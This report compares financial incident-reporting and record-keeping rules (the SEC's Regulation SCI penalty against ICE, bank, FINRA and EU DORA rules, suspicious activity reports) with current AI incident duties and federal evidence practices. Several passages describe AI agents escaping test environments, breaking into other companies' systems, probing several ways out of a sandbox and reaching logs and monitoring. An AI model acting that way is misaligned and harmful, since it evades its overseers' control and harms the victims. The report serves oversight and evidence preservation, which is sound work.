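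The delay came partly from ICE's incident plan. Its email system alerted the subsidiaries' compliance staff only to incidents that the security team rated high or critical. Yet under the same plan, any systems intrusion might require immediate notice to the SEC, whatever its rating, and staff were supposed to inform compliance as quickly as possible. A company that uses one severity scale for both technical triage and legal notice can easily repeat this mistake, because it may need to notify a regulator of an intrusion before anyone knows whether it did damage.

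Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from the penalty, though they accepted that the subsidiaries had broken the rule. They called the violation a "foot fault" and pointed out that the SEC's order did not contest the finding of trivial impact, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Commissioners Peirce, Uyeda Slam SEC’s $10 Million Penalty Targeting Intercontinental Exchange (ICE)* (2024). In The Record's *SEC slaps $10 million penalty on owner of NY Stock Exchange* (2024), a company spokesperson described the intrusion as an unsuccessful attempt to access the network, with no impact on market operations, but did not mention the stolen configuration data.

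The legal dispute is about when a firm must be able to judge an event's impact. The exemption covers any event that "has had" a trivial impact and any that the firm reasonably estimates would have one. Read literally, the first part could excuse ICE, since the event did prove trivial. Under the SEC's narrower reading, a firm that cannot make its estimate when it concludes that an event has occurred must notify the SEC and revise its assessment later. The text could be clearer, but the SEC's reading fits the purpose of the rule better. On the literal reading, a firm could investigate for a week, find little damage and owe no notice for that week, even though the SEC might have needed the information during that time.

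The regulator also has a reason to want early notice of events that prove harmless. The SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said that several reports from different firms would allow the agency to take swift steps to protect markets (SEC, 2024). In April 2021, hackers were using the same flaw against several companies. ICE could judge the damage to its own network, but not how far the attack had spread through the financial system.

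This is a better argument for the duty than for the size of the penalty. In its order, the SEC identified no investor who lost money because of the delay. Morrison Foerster's *A $10 Million Civil Penalty for Delayed Reporting* describes the penalty as apparently the second highest the SEC had yet imposed over a cyber incident. The SEC cited earlier violations by several of the subsidiaries, including failures in the backup plans of two exchanges that it had penalised under Regulation SCI in 2018. But $10 million was less than half a day's net revenue for ICE, based on the quarterly figure of $2.3 billion in The Record. A much smaller penalty might not have changed how the company handles notices, though a first notice by phone would have taken little effort.

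In 2023 the SEC proposed to end the exemption for intrusions, so that firms would have to report every one immediately. It also proposed to extend Regulation SCI to more firms, including the largest brokers. ICE commented on the proposal (Jarkowski, 2023). The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, after the agency's leadership had changed. The eCFR text from July 2026 shows no amendment to Rule 1002 since 2014, so the reporting duty and the exemption both stand as they did in the ICE case.

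### Banks, brokers and the European Union

Other financial regulators have different rules on which event starts the time limit for reporting and how much a firm must report. The last row of the table covers public disclosure to investors.

| Rule | What starts the clock | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation SCI | A responsible manager has a reasonable basis to conclude that an event occurred | Immediately, then in writing within 24 hours | Updates, an interim report if needed, and a final report |
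| US bank rule | The bank determines that a notifiable incident occurred | As soon as possible, within 36 hours | None required |
| FINRA Rule 4530 | The firm knows of a listed event or concludes that it broke certain rules, or should have done | Promptly, within 30 days | Quarterly statistics on customer complaints |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | The firm classifies the incident as major | Within 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident | An intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report |
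| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company determines that a cybersecurity incident is material | Public filing within four business days | An amendment if required information was missing |

The three federal agencies that supervise banks adopted the 36-hour rule in 2021, and banks have had to comply since May 2022. The rule doesn't prescribe a form or list of contents for the notice, so a bank can phone or email its supervisor to say that something serious has happened. The agencies wanted an early warning and left the details to ordinary contact between supervisors and banks.

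That approach works because bank supervisors already have broad powers to examine banks and, at the largest ones, staff who work there permanently. A regulator without such access to AI developers would learn little from a phone call unless it could also demand a report afterwards.

The bank rule also has a high threshold. A bank must report an incident only if it has materially disrupted or degraded the bank's services, an important business line or operations on which financial stability depends, or is reasonably likely to do so. The agencies expected about 150 notices a year from all the banks in the country, while the SEC's estimates imply about 240 a year from only 48 firms. A break-in like the one at ICE, with no effect on operations, would probably not have met the bank rule's threshold.

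The bank rule also leaves open how long a bank may take to determine that it has a notifiable incident. The agencies first proposed to start the 36 hours when the bank "believes in good faith" that such an incident has occurred. After the industry objected that this standard was too subjective, they changed the starting point to when the bank determines that one has occurred. The new wording is clearer, but a bank that takes longer to decide also has a later deadline. Companies that provide services to banks must separately tell their bank customers as soon as possible about an incident likely to disrupt the service for four hours or more. The AI equivalent would be a duty on cloud providers to warn the developers that use them.

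FINRA Rule 4530 deals mainly with misconduct and legal trouble at brokers. Brokers must report events such as customer complaints that allege theft or forgery, and findings by other regulators. A broker that concludes it has broken securities or other financial rules must also report this, but only if the violation is serious. Examples in FINRA's guidance include conduct with a widespread impact and a material failure of the firm's systems that affects many customers.

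The phrase "reasonably should have concluded" is the most useful part of Rule 4530 for other fields, because it prevents a broker from postponing its deadline by refusing to draw a conclusion that the facts already support. Thirty days would be far too slow for an intrusion in progress, but it gives a company enough time to investigate whether it broke a rule. An AI developer could need a short deadline for an agent that is still active outside its test environment and a longer one for the discovery that a safety procedure had not worked for months.

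DORA has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and trading venues in the EU since January 2025, and it sets more precise stages than Regulation SCI. A firm must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The second deadline is meant to prevent slow classification. Suppose the exchange in the May example were in the EU and became aware of the intrusion at 09:10 on 6 May. If it classified the incident as major at 15:00, the first notice would be due by 19:00. If it classified the incident at 08:00 the next day, the notice would be due at 09:10, 70 minutes later. However, a firm that takes more than 24 hours to classify an incident still gets four hours from classification, so the 24-hour deadline puts pressure on firms but is not an absolute limit.

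The EU criteria for a major incident include the number of clients affected, the length of the outage, data loss and economic damage. They also give special weight to successful malicious access that may lead to data loss. The break-in at ICE might therefore have required rapid notice under DORA even though the damage was small.

DORA also requires national supervisors to acknowledge each report and allows them to send the firm feedback, including anonymised information about similar threats. The EU's financial supervisory bodies must publish yearly aggregate figures on major incidents, so outsiders can see how many occur and of what kind without learning which firm had which incident. Regulation SCI requires no such publication, which makes it harder for anyone outside the SEC to judge whether the agency does anything useful with the roughly 240 notices it receives each year.

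### Public disclosure on Form 8-K

The four-day rule on material cybersecurity incidents from the first section is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, in force since December 2023. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and material effects, but need not reveal technical details that would hinder its response. It must decide whether the incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. The US Attorney General can postpone disclosure if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

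The ICE case shows how little the duty to notify regulators overlaps with the duty to disclose incidents publicly. On 21 May 2024, a senior SEC official clarified that Item 1.05 requires companies to disclose only incidents they have determined to be material (Skey and Wu, 2024, *SEC Remains Focused on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents*). The next day, the SEC announced the penalty against ICE over an intrusion that ICE's subsidiaries considered trivial.

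The duty to disclose an incident publicly can also conflict with the duty to notify regulators in confidence. In May 2025, five banking and securities associations, including SIFMA, petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. They argued that it forces companies to publicise attacks before containing them, interferes with confidential reporting to the authorities and gives criminals leverage. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, a ransomware group had already complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the attack. By July 2025, a manufacturers' association, a bank and several consumer and privacy groups had commented on the petition, according to the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025). Merken and Scarcella still described the four-day duty as current law in September 2026.

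The associations' argument is strongest when an attack is still in progress. But rescinding the item would leave only the general disclosure rules to inform investors, because investors don't see confidential notices.

Item 1.05 would apply to AI developers once their shares trade publicly. Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026, so it may be among the first specialised frontier developers to come under the rule. Many safety incidents would not need to be disclosed under Item 1.05 because they would not be material, and others because they would not count as cybersecurity incidents. The rule defines those as unauthorised events on or through a company's information systems that jeopardise the systems or the information in them. If an agent escaped from a developer's test environment and broke into another company, the developer's own systems might be unharmed, and Item 1.05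 might not apply to the developer however serious the event was. Other securities rules could still require the developer to tell investors. The break-in would more easily meet the definition for the other company, so if both were listed, Item 1.05 could require only the victim to disclose it.

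## What do suspicious activity reports show about secret reporting on a large scale?

American financial firms file about 13,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) a day under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. By comparison, the SEC receives only a few hundred incident notices a year under Regulation SCI.

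### From a suspicion to a report

FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists banks, brokers, casinos, insurers, mutual funds and money transfer firms as businesses that must file suspicious activity reports. FinCEN postponed the requirement for investment advisers from January 2026 to January 2028, according to Katten's *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs* (2026).

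A bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The threshold for some other suspected crimes is $25,000 when the bank can't identify a suspect. The bank must report crimes by its insiders whatever the amount. "Has reason to suspect" serves the same purpose as "reasonably should have concluded" in FINRA Rule 4530.

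Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,500 in cash on each of four days. Banks must routinely report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in one day, and splitting a sum to avoid that report is a crime. Under FinCEN's 2025 guidance, amounts just under the limit don't by themselves require a suspicious activity report. If the owner also asks the teller how to stay below the limit, the bank has reason to suspect him and must file one.

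The bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one. If it has no suspect, it may take up to another 30 days to look for one. A bank that detects the restaurant owner's deposits on 2 March 2026 must file by 1 April. For matters that need immediate attention, such as ongoing money laundering, it must also telephone a law enforcement agency straight away.

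The bank keeps a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years after filing, in this case until 1 April 2031. It doesn't send the documents with the report, but it must hand them over if FinCEN, its supervisor or a law enforcement agency asks. So the government gets a short account of every case and collects the evidence only for the few it pursues.

### When the activity continues

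In October 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Banks and their examiners came to treat this as a duty to review each reported customer again. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies said no such duty exists and banks may rely on their ordinary monitoring if it is reasonably designed. A bank that still prefers the old cycle would watch the restaurant owner's account for 90 days after the first report, until 30 June, and file again by 30 July.

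The same guidance confirmed that a bank need not document a decision not to file. By contrast, the broker rule on stolen customer data requires brokers to record why they decided to notify nobody. The SAR approach saves a great deal of paperwork, but an examiner who later finds an unreported crime may be unable to tell whether the bank misjudged the case or never looked at it. That drawback may be acceptable with millions of alerts a year, but a company with a few dozen incidents a year would save very little by not recording its reasons.

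### Secrecy for the investigation, immunity for the bank

Federal law forbids a bank and its staff from telling anyone involved in a transaction that they have reported it. A money transfer firm that receives a subpoena for a SAR must refuse to produce it and tell FinCEN about the request, according to FinCEN's *Disclosure Prohibited*. Government employees who know of a report may not reveal it to those involved either, unless their official duties require it.

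This secrecy mainly serves investigators. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) explains that a suspect who learns of a report may destroy evidence, move the money or flee. Secrecy also protects the employee who wrote the report from an angry customer. The customer gains little from it, because he can't correct an accusation he doesn't know about.

The ban covers the report and anything that would reveal it, but not the underlying facts. Banks had often been too nervous to rely on this distinction, so on 2 September 2026 FinCEN and the banking agencies issued a joint statement to reassure them. A bank may tell a customer that it has restricted his account because of suspected fraud. Even if the customer could guess from this that a report exists, the bank hasn't broken the rule, according to National Law Review's *New Guidance Addresses SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communications*.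 An AI regulator could make the same distinction, keeping a developer's notice secret but letting the developer warn the company whose systems its agent had entered.

The second protection is immunity from civil suits, which Congress created in 1992 to encourage reporting. A customer can't win damages from a bank for reporting him, even if he turns out to be innocent. Courts have disagreed about whether the bank needs a good-faith suspicion. One federal appeals court held in *Lopez v. First Union* (1997) that it does, while another held in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999) that the statute contains no such condition, which would protect even malicious reports from civil suits.

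Neither protection shields a bank from punishment for its own misconduct. If a SAR shows that a bank ignored a money launderer for three years, the bank's supervisor can read the report and act on it.

### How much investigators use the reports

Financial firms filed 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed 2.8 million of them. The evidence on what investigators do with the reports depends heavily on the measure used.

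FinCEN's own figures are mostly favourable. In 88.6% of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened that year, the main subject appeared in at least one Bank Secrecy Act report. But that figure counts routine reports of large cash transactions, which named two-thirds of the subjects, and a report may be in the database without helping an investigation. The share of investigations that began with a report is a better measure. For the IRS it was 11.7%, and most of those began with a SAR, so SARs prompted roughly one IRS investigation in ten.

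FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its search tool, and 90% of them said the data helped them find new leads. FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of the results. The survey also covered only people who use the database, who were likely to think well of it.

In 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed a wider group, staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and estimated that more than 72% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This is stronger evidence that the database is useful, but it doesn't show what share of the reports anyone needed.

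The best-known figure on how many suspicious activity reports (SARs) are useful comes from a 2018 survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. The institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 SARs. At the median bank, about 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The institute lobbies for lighter rules. Its measure also misses useful reports, because an investigator can learn what he needs from a SAR without contacting the bank. The true share of useful reports is probably higher than 4%, though nobody has shown how much higher.

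Most SARs probably never play a part in a case. In the five programmes for which FinCEN gives figures, about 20,000 SARs in the 2025 fiscal year named subjects of FBI investigations, or 0.4% of the year's filings. This is only a rough measure, because other agencies used other reports and a SAR that nobody needs today may matter in a few years.

The reports could still be worth collecting, though the SAR database seems more useful for searching past reports than for alerting investigators to new suspects. An investigator who already has a suspect can search for his name across the reports of thousands of firms, including firms that each saw only one odd transfer. FinCEN also uses the reports to describe new methods of crime. In August 2025, for example, it published an analysis and an advisory on Chinese money laundering networks.

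The cost is harder to establish. GAO studied 11 banks and found that complying with the whole Bank Secrecy Act in 2018 directly cost each bank between $14,000 and $21 million. That was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and under 1% at each of the three largest. GAO warned that its sample could not represent the industry. The 19 banks in the industry survey reported spending $2.4 billion a year on all their anti-money-laundering work, which includes more than SARs.

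### Why a bank files when in doubt

A bank can face a very large penalty for failing to report a criminal, but it normally pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer, because the law sets no penalty for an unnecessary report and the bank's immunity blocks the customer's lawsuit. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties, nearly all of it on TD Bank, which had failed to file thousands of SARs, among other failings.

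In a made-up example, a report costs a bank $500 in staff time, and missing a real case would cost it $1 million. Filing would be cheaper whenever the chance of a real case exceeds one in 2,000. For the least suspicious transactions the bank reports, about 1,999 of every 2,000 reports would be false alarms, but reporting them would still make sense for the bank. People in the industry call this defensive filing.

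The economist Előd Takáts modelled excessive reporting by banks in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, the bank knows more about its customers than the government does, and its reports help only if they separate the worrying transactions from the rest. Higher fines improve reporting up to a point. Beyond that point, the bank reports so many transactions that the government can no longer pick out the important cases. Takáts therefore recommends lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

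Nobody can count defensive reports directly, because banks don't state their motive on the form. The rise in filings since 2022 could come from more fraud or more payments as easily as from more defensive filing. But the Treasury now accepts that defensive filing is a problem. Its under secretary John Hurley said in 2025 that SARs should give investigators the most useful information instead of "overwhelming the system with noise", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*.

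The changes the Treasury proposed in 2026 would affect how banks decide whether to file a report. In April FinCEN proposed that banks with a proper compliance programme should face major action only for "significant or systemic failures" in running it. It conceded that no firm can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. If a single missed report no longer exposes a bank to major action, the bank has less reason to file on a faint suspicion. Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't revise the SAR requirements.

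In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that his department was also working on higher dollar thresholds, with some credit for banks that have known a customer for a long time (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*). A higher threshold would cut the number of reports, but it is a crude filter because a small payment can finance a terrorist attack. Changing the penalty seems the better remedy because it lets the bank use what it knows about the customer.

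### Two breaches of confidentiality

In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, a series based on more than 2,100 leaked SARs. The SARs described about $2 trillion in transactions between 1999 and 2017. Natalie Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, had passed SARs to a BuzzFeed reporter. She said she was acting as a whistleblower. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received a six-month prison sentence in 2021.

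The journalists reported that large banks had kept moving money for customers they had described as suspicious. Filing a SAR doesn't oblige a bank to close the account, and investigators sometimes want it kept open. But a bank can also file, keep collecting the customer's fees and consider its duty done. Outsiders learned of this only because someone broke the law by leaking the reports, and the banks could say little in their defence because the law forbade them to discuss SARs. The leaked SARs made up less than 0.02% of those filed between 2011 and 2017, and many had been gathered for particular investigations, so they can't show how common the practice was.

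The leak shows that confidentiality depends on everyone with access to SARs, and 464 agencies can use FinCEN's search tool. Later filing figures show that banks kept reporting after the leak, but the law requires them to. If reporting had been voluntary, it might well have stopped.

On 24 November 2026, FinCEN disclosed unauthorised access to a "limited subset of its systems". It took some systems offline and did not say whether the intruder had stolen data, according to IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026). Firms that used one of FinCEN's electronic filing channels received an extension until 30 December to file reports due from 18 November onwards. The banking agencies promised not to punish firms that missed reports because of the disruption, according to Newsroom America's *US Bank Regulators Pledge No Enforcement Over BSA Reporting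 Failures* (2026).

A government office that collected AI incident notices would face the same danger, because a notice might describe a weakness the developer hasn't yet repaired or a way to get around a model's limits. If developers kept the detailed logs themselves, as banks keep their supporting documents, a thief could take less from the regulator.

### Reports about others and reports about oneself

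A bank usually files a SAR about a customer, and filing protects the bank. An AI developer would usually be reporting its own failure, so a notice about a break-in by its own agent would give its regulator, and perhaps the victims, evidence against it. Immunity modelled on the SAR rule would stop lawsuits over the act of reporting, but a developer is unlikely to fear those, so some proposals for AI would also limit how the authorities can use a report. The secrecy rule would also matter less, because the suspect would be the company that wrote the notice.

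AI regulators should therefore worry at least as much about developers failing to report as about defensive filing. Defensive filing could still arise if a law combined heavy fines for missed reports with a vague trigger, such as any unexpected behaviour by a model.

Some SARs are closer to the notices an AI developer would send a regulator. A bank that reports an employee for theft also reveals that its own controls failed. In the 2025 fiscal year, firms marked about 74,000 SARs as involving a cyber event, and some of these events were attacks on the firms' own systems. Even in these reports, the firm can usually present itself as the victim of someone else's crime.

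AI would also have far fewer filers than finance. About 335,000 firms and other filers send FinCEN reports of some kind, while there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers. The ten largest filers of SARs produced about 45% of them in the 2024 fiscal year, an average of more than 200,000 each, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. By comparison, four frontier developers disclosed roughly 30 cases in total between July and October 2026. At that volume, one official could read every notice and call the engineer who wrote it, so the regulator would not need to rely on searches.

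An AI regulator would find it much harder than FinCEN does to keep companies anonymous, because there are so few AI developers. FinCEN can publish trends drawn from thousands of banks without exposing any of them. If an AI regulator announced that one developer's agent had escaped through a flaw in a certain type of test environment, engineers at the other companies could probably guess which developer it was.

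## What incident records must AI developers keep today?

No AI law in the EU or the United States regulates incident records as closely as Rule 17a-4 regulates brokers' records. EU law requires frontier developers to document serious incidents, and a code that most of them have signed adds a five-year retention period. Three American states require developers to report critical safety incidents but have few rules about the evidence behind the reports. The most detailed list of evidence comes from the US federal government, but developers don't have to follow it.

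### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to keep technical documentation, automatic logs and documentation of serious incidents. Only the last is an incident record, but an investigator would want all three.

Technical documentation describes how a company built and tested its product. For a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, the provider must keep it for ten years after putting the system on the market. Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, must also document their training, testing and evaluation results, and the EU's AI Office can ask to see this documentation. If such a provider is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy for ten years after the model's release. An investigator can learn from these documents which tests a model passed before release,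 but not what went wrong afterwards.

High-risk systems must also log events automatically throughout their life. The provider and any business that uses the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A bank must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Six months is short compared with the retention periods in finance, but the rule requires raw logs to be kept even before anyone knows that something has gone wrong. TechRadar recommends that companies keep audit logs long enough to cover late discoveries, citing delays of 72 days, 84 days and about four months. Logs kept for six months would still have been available after all three delays. However, the high-risk rules do not yet apply, and when they do, they will not cover an agent that a developer is testing in its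 own laboratory, because that agent is not a high-risk system on the market.

Under Article 73 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities after a serious incident before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An online compliance guide, Standard Intelligence's *incident response*, tells companies to save the evidence before they roll back or reconfigure a model, unless the system is still causing harm. The advice is sensible but goes further than the article, which restricts investigations and not repairs.

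Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which covers the leading models of every large developer. It doesn't set a retention period for this documentation or list the logs a developer must save.

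### Five years under the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Independent experts wrote it, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises the Code's requirements for serious incidents. A developer must look for incidents involving its models in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report them. Its reports to the authorities must describe the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the corrective actions, and include a root cause analysis. It must keep all related documentation for at least five years, as exchanges must under Regulation SCI.

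A root cause analysis identifies what made an incident possible, beyond its immediate cause. In the invented case from the first section, an agent reached the internet through a misconfigured server. The developer would need to find out why nobody had checked the server's settings and why an engineer had dismissed an earlier connection as a glitch. That would require the old settings, the February log entry and the developer's own test procedures. A developer that expects to write a root cause analysis therefore has a practical reason to keep much more than the final report.

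The Code is less clear about how far its five-year retention period covers raw logs. A developer could argue that a network log becomes documentation of an incident only when someone connects it to one, so deleting it earlier would not breach the Code.

The Code binds only companies that sign it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the incident rules, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still document serious incidents, because that duty comes from the Act, but it has not promised to keep the documents for five years. It must also show the AI Office in some other way that it complies with the Act.

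Outsiders can't easily tell how developers keep these records. In a review of company documents up to October 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had response plans specifically for AI safety incidents and was still improving them. A company may well keep a good incident log without publishing its procedures.

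### State laws that require reports

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, according to LawAI, a think tank on AI law. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but not to keep the evidence behind those reports. A report must give the date of the incident, a short description and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The law's only retention period applies to certain safety documents that developers must publish, including a report on each new frontier model. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from these documents, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

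A developer could therefore submit an accurate report, delete the logs the next day and still comply with SB 53. Section 1519 and the duty to preserve evidence for expected lawsuits might still prohibit the deletion, but both depend on what the developer intended or expected.

California could enforce longer retention indirectly. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each developer decides what to promise in its framework, but if one promised to keep incident logs for five years, California could hold it to that promise.

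New York came closer to a real record-keeping rule. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep these records for as long as they offered the model and for five years afterwards. The rule covered tests before release, not incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the amended version follows California's law more closely.

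New York and Illinois do not appear to specify what evidence developers must keep to support an incident report either. GovAI examined the state and EU reporting rules in September 2026 and recommended that they specify what data developers must preserve, which suggests that none of the states already had a clear list.

China's 2023 "deep synthesis" rules, which cover AI-generated media, require service providers to remove illegal or harmful content, preserve records and report to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. The rules deal with content, so they would probably not cover an agent that broke out of a test environment.

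### The federal evidence practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the NSA and CISA, defines control incidents and near misses. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency that also protects sensitive government networks, and CISA is the main civilian cybersecurity agency. They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Unlike the EU's rules on high-risk systems, it therefore covers the stage at which the roughly 30 incidents disclosed in 2026 occurred.

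One of the ten practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. According to National Law Review, developers should preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the environments the agent worked in, and the sandbox and network logs. They should also preserve any actions and tool calls (the model's requests to use another program, for example to open a file) that the controls rejected. Rejected calls can show that an agent tried several ways out of its test environment before one worked.

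The logs should be time-stamped, tamper-resistant and detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did, which tools it called and what reasoning it wrote out. In finance, the danger is that an employee will alter a record, but at an AI developer the agent itself may be able to reach the log. The agencies therefore also advise developers to make sure that agents cannot access or interfere with logs and monitoring.

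One common technique addresses both dangers. The system immediately sends each log entry to a separate machine that the agent cannot reach, and adds a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later changes an entry, its code no longer matches, and they must recalculate that code and every later one to hide the change. An outsider who holds a copy of the latest code can still detect the change.

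Saving the weights costs little compared with training. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But a training run can produce many checkpoints, and every extra copy gives thieves another target. The agencies warn developers to watch closely for ways someone could copy the weights, so copies kept as evidence need as much protection as the originals.

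The test environment is easier to lose. The practices recommend that, where possible, developers discard each machine after one task, so that an agent cannot leave anything behind for the next. They also call for rebuilding compromised environments after an incident. Either step destroys evidence unless the developer copies the environment first. In the invented case, the engineer noticed the connection 12 days after it happened. A single-use machine would have been gone by then, and she would have had only the logs and any configuration files she could use to rebuild it.

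Developers need to preserve these materials only to the extent necessary to investigate, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also reports. This spares them from storing huge amounts of data after a minor lapse, but it also lets the company under investigation decide how much evidence the investigation needs.

The practices include most of the steps of a root cause analysis. People should verify the key facts, and AI models from a different family than the one involved should cross-check them, presumably because a related model might share the same flaw. Investigators should find out whether similar agents took part or evaded their controls in the same way. Before restarting, the developer should confirm that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. It should also write an after-action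 report and document the decision to resume and the risk it has accepted.

None of this is compulsory. The NSA (2026) "strongly" encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices, but sets no penalty for ignoring them. National Law Review's account of the practices gives no retention period in months or years. The law firm that wrote the account expects courts to use them as a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. A developer that discarded its weights and logs during an investigation might then have to explain in court why it ignored federal advice. If it deleted them a week after closing the investigation, its opponents would have a much weaker argument based on the practices.

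### Proposals to specify the evidence

GovAI wants the law to specify what developers must preserve. Its September brief also calls for independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and for more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, both of which depend on what the developer kept. GovAI notes that voluntary investigations of some of the 2026 incidents produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

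The main difficulty with a list of records in a statute is that it goes out of date. For 25 years, American brokers could keep electronic records only in write-once storage, and AI systems change faster than brokers' databases. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep enough evidence to reconstruct an agent's actions and letting a regulator update the detailed list.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would confidentially share information about AI security incidents and near misses. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other companies wrote the draft proposal and opened it for comment on 4 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. The announcement sets out the group's principles but doesn't list the evidence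 that members would have to preserve.

That list has nine categories, according to a commentary by TinyFish, a company that builds web agents. Together, TinyFish and Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) name seven of them: prompts, agent traces (step-by-step records of runs), tool calls, identities, permissions, credentials and human approvals.

The SAFE categories and the federal practices overlap less than expected. The table applies the two sets to the invented case, but it omits two SAFE categories, so SAFE may cover more than the table shows.

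| Evidence | What it could show in the invented case | Named in |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Whether the instructions clearly banned internet access | SAFE |
| Agent traces | The steps that led to the misconfigured server | Both |
| Written reasoning | Whether the agent's text treated the server as part of the exercise | Federal practices |
| Tool calls | Which commands copied the file | Both |
| Rejected tool calls | Whether the agent had tried other ways out | Federal practices |
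| Sandbox and network logs | When the connection opened and where it led | Federal practices |
| Weights and checkpoints | Whether the same model does it again in a rerun | Federal practices |
| Test environment | Whether the server was the only opening | Federal practices |
| Identities, permissions and credentials | Which agent acted and what it could access | SAFE |
| Human approvals | Who allowed the test to go ahead | SAFE |

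The federal list is better for finding out why a model behaved as it did, and the SAFE list is better for finding out who gave it the access it used. Investigators need both because without the permissions and approvals, they might blame the model for using a password that an employee should never have given it, and without the weights and logs, they could not test whether the model would do the same thing elsewhere.

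The SAFE draft does not excuse a company from reporting an incident that happened because an agent mistook a real environment for a simulated one, according to Axios. The agent's written reasoning is often the best evidence of such a mistake, but it is not conclusive, because what a model writes before acting does not always reflect what determined the action.

TinyFish objects that if an institution relies on a list of required evidence, it may never count an event as an incident when the event leaves none of the listed traces. This is a danger if companies use the list to test whether an incident happened. The objection is weaker if the list only sets the minimum they must keep, because without a minimum a company can keep less and still claim to have kept everything relevant.

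### NIST's plans for log guidance

More detailed federal guidance on logs may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice dated 2 November, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work after its May workshop. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that this work could lead to an update of SP 800-92, NIST's 2006 guide to managing computer logs. The new material would cover events in a model's life cycle, automatic measurements of how a system runs, the origin of data and models, and forensic evidence. NIST has set no deadlines for it.

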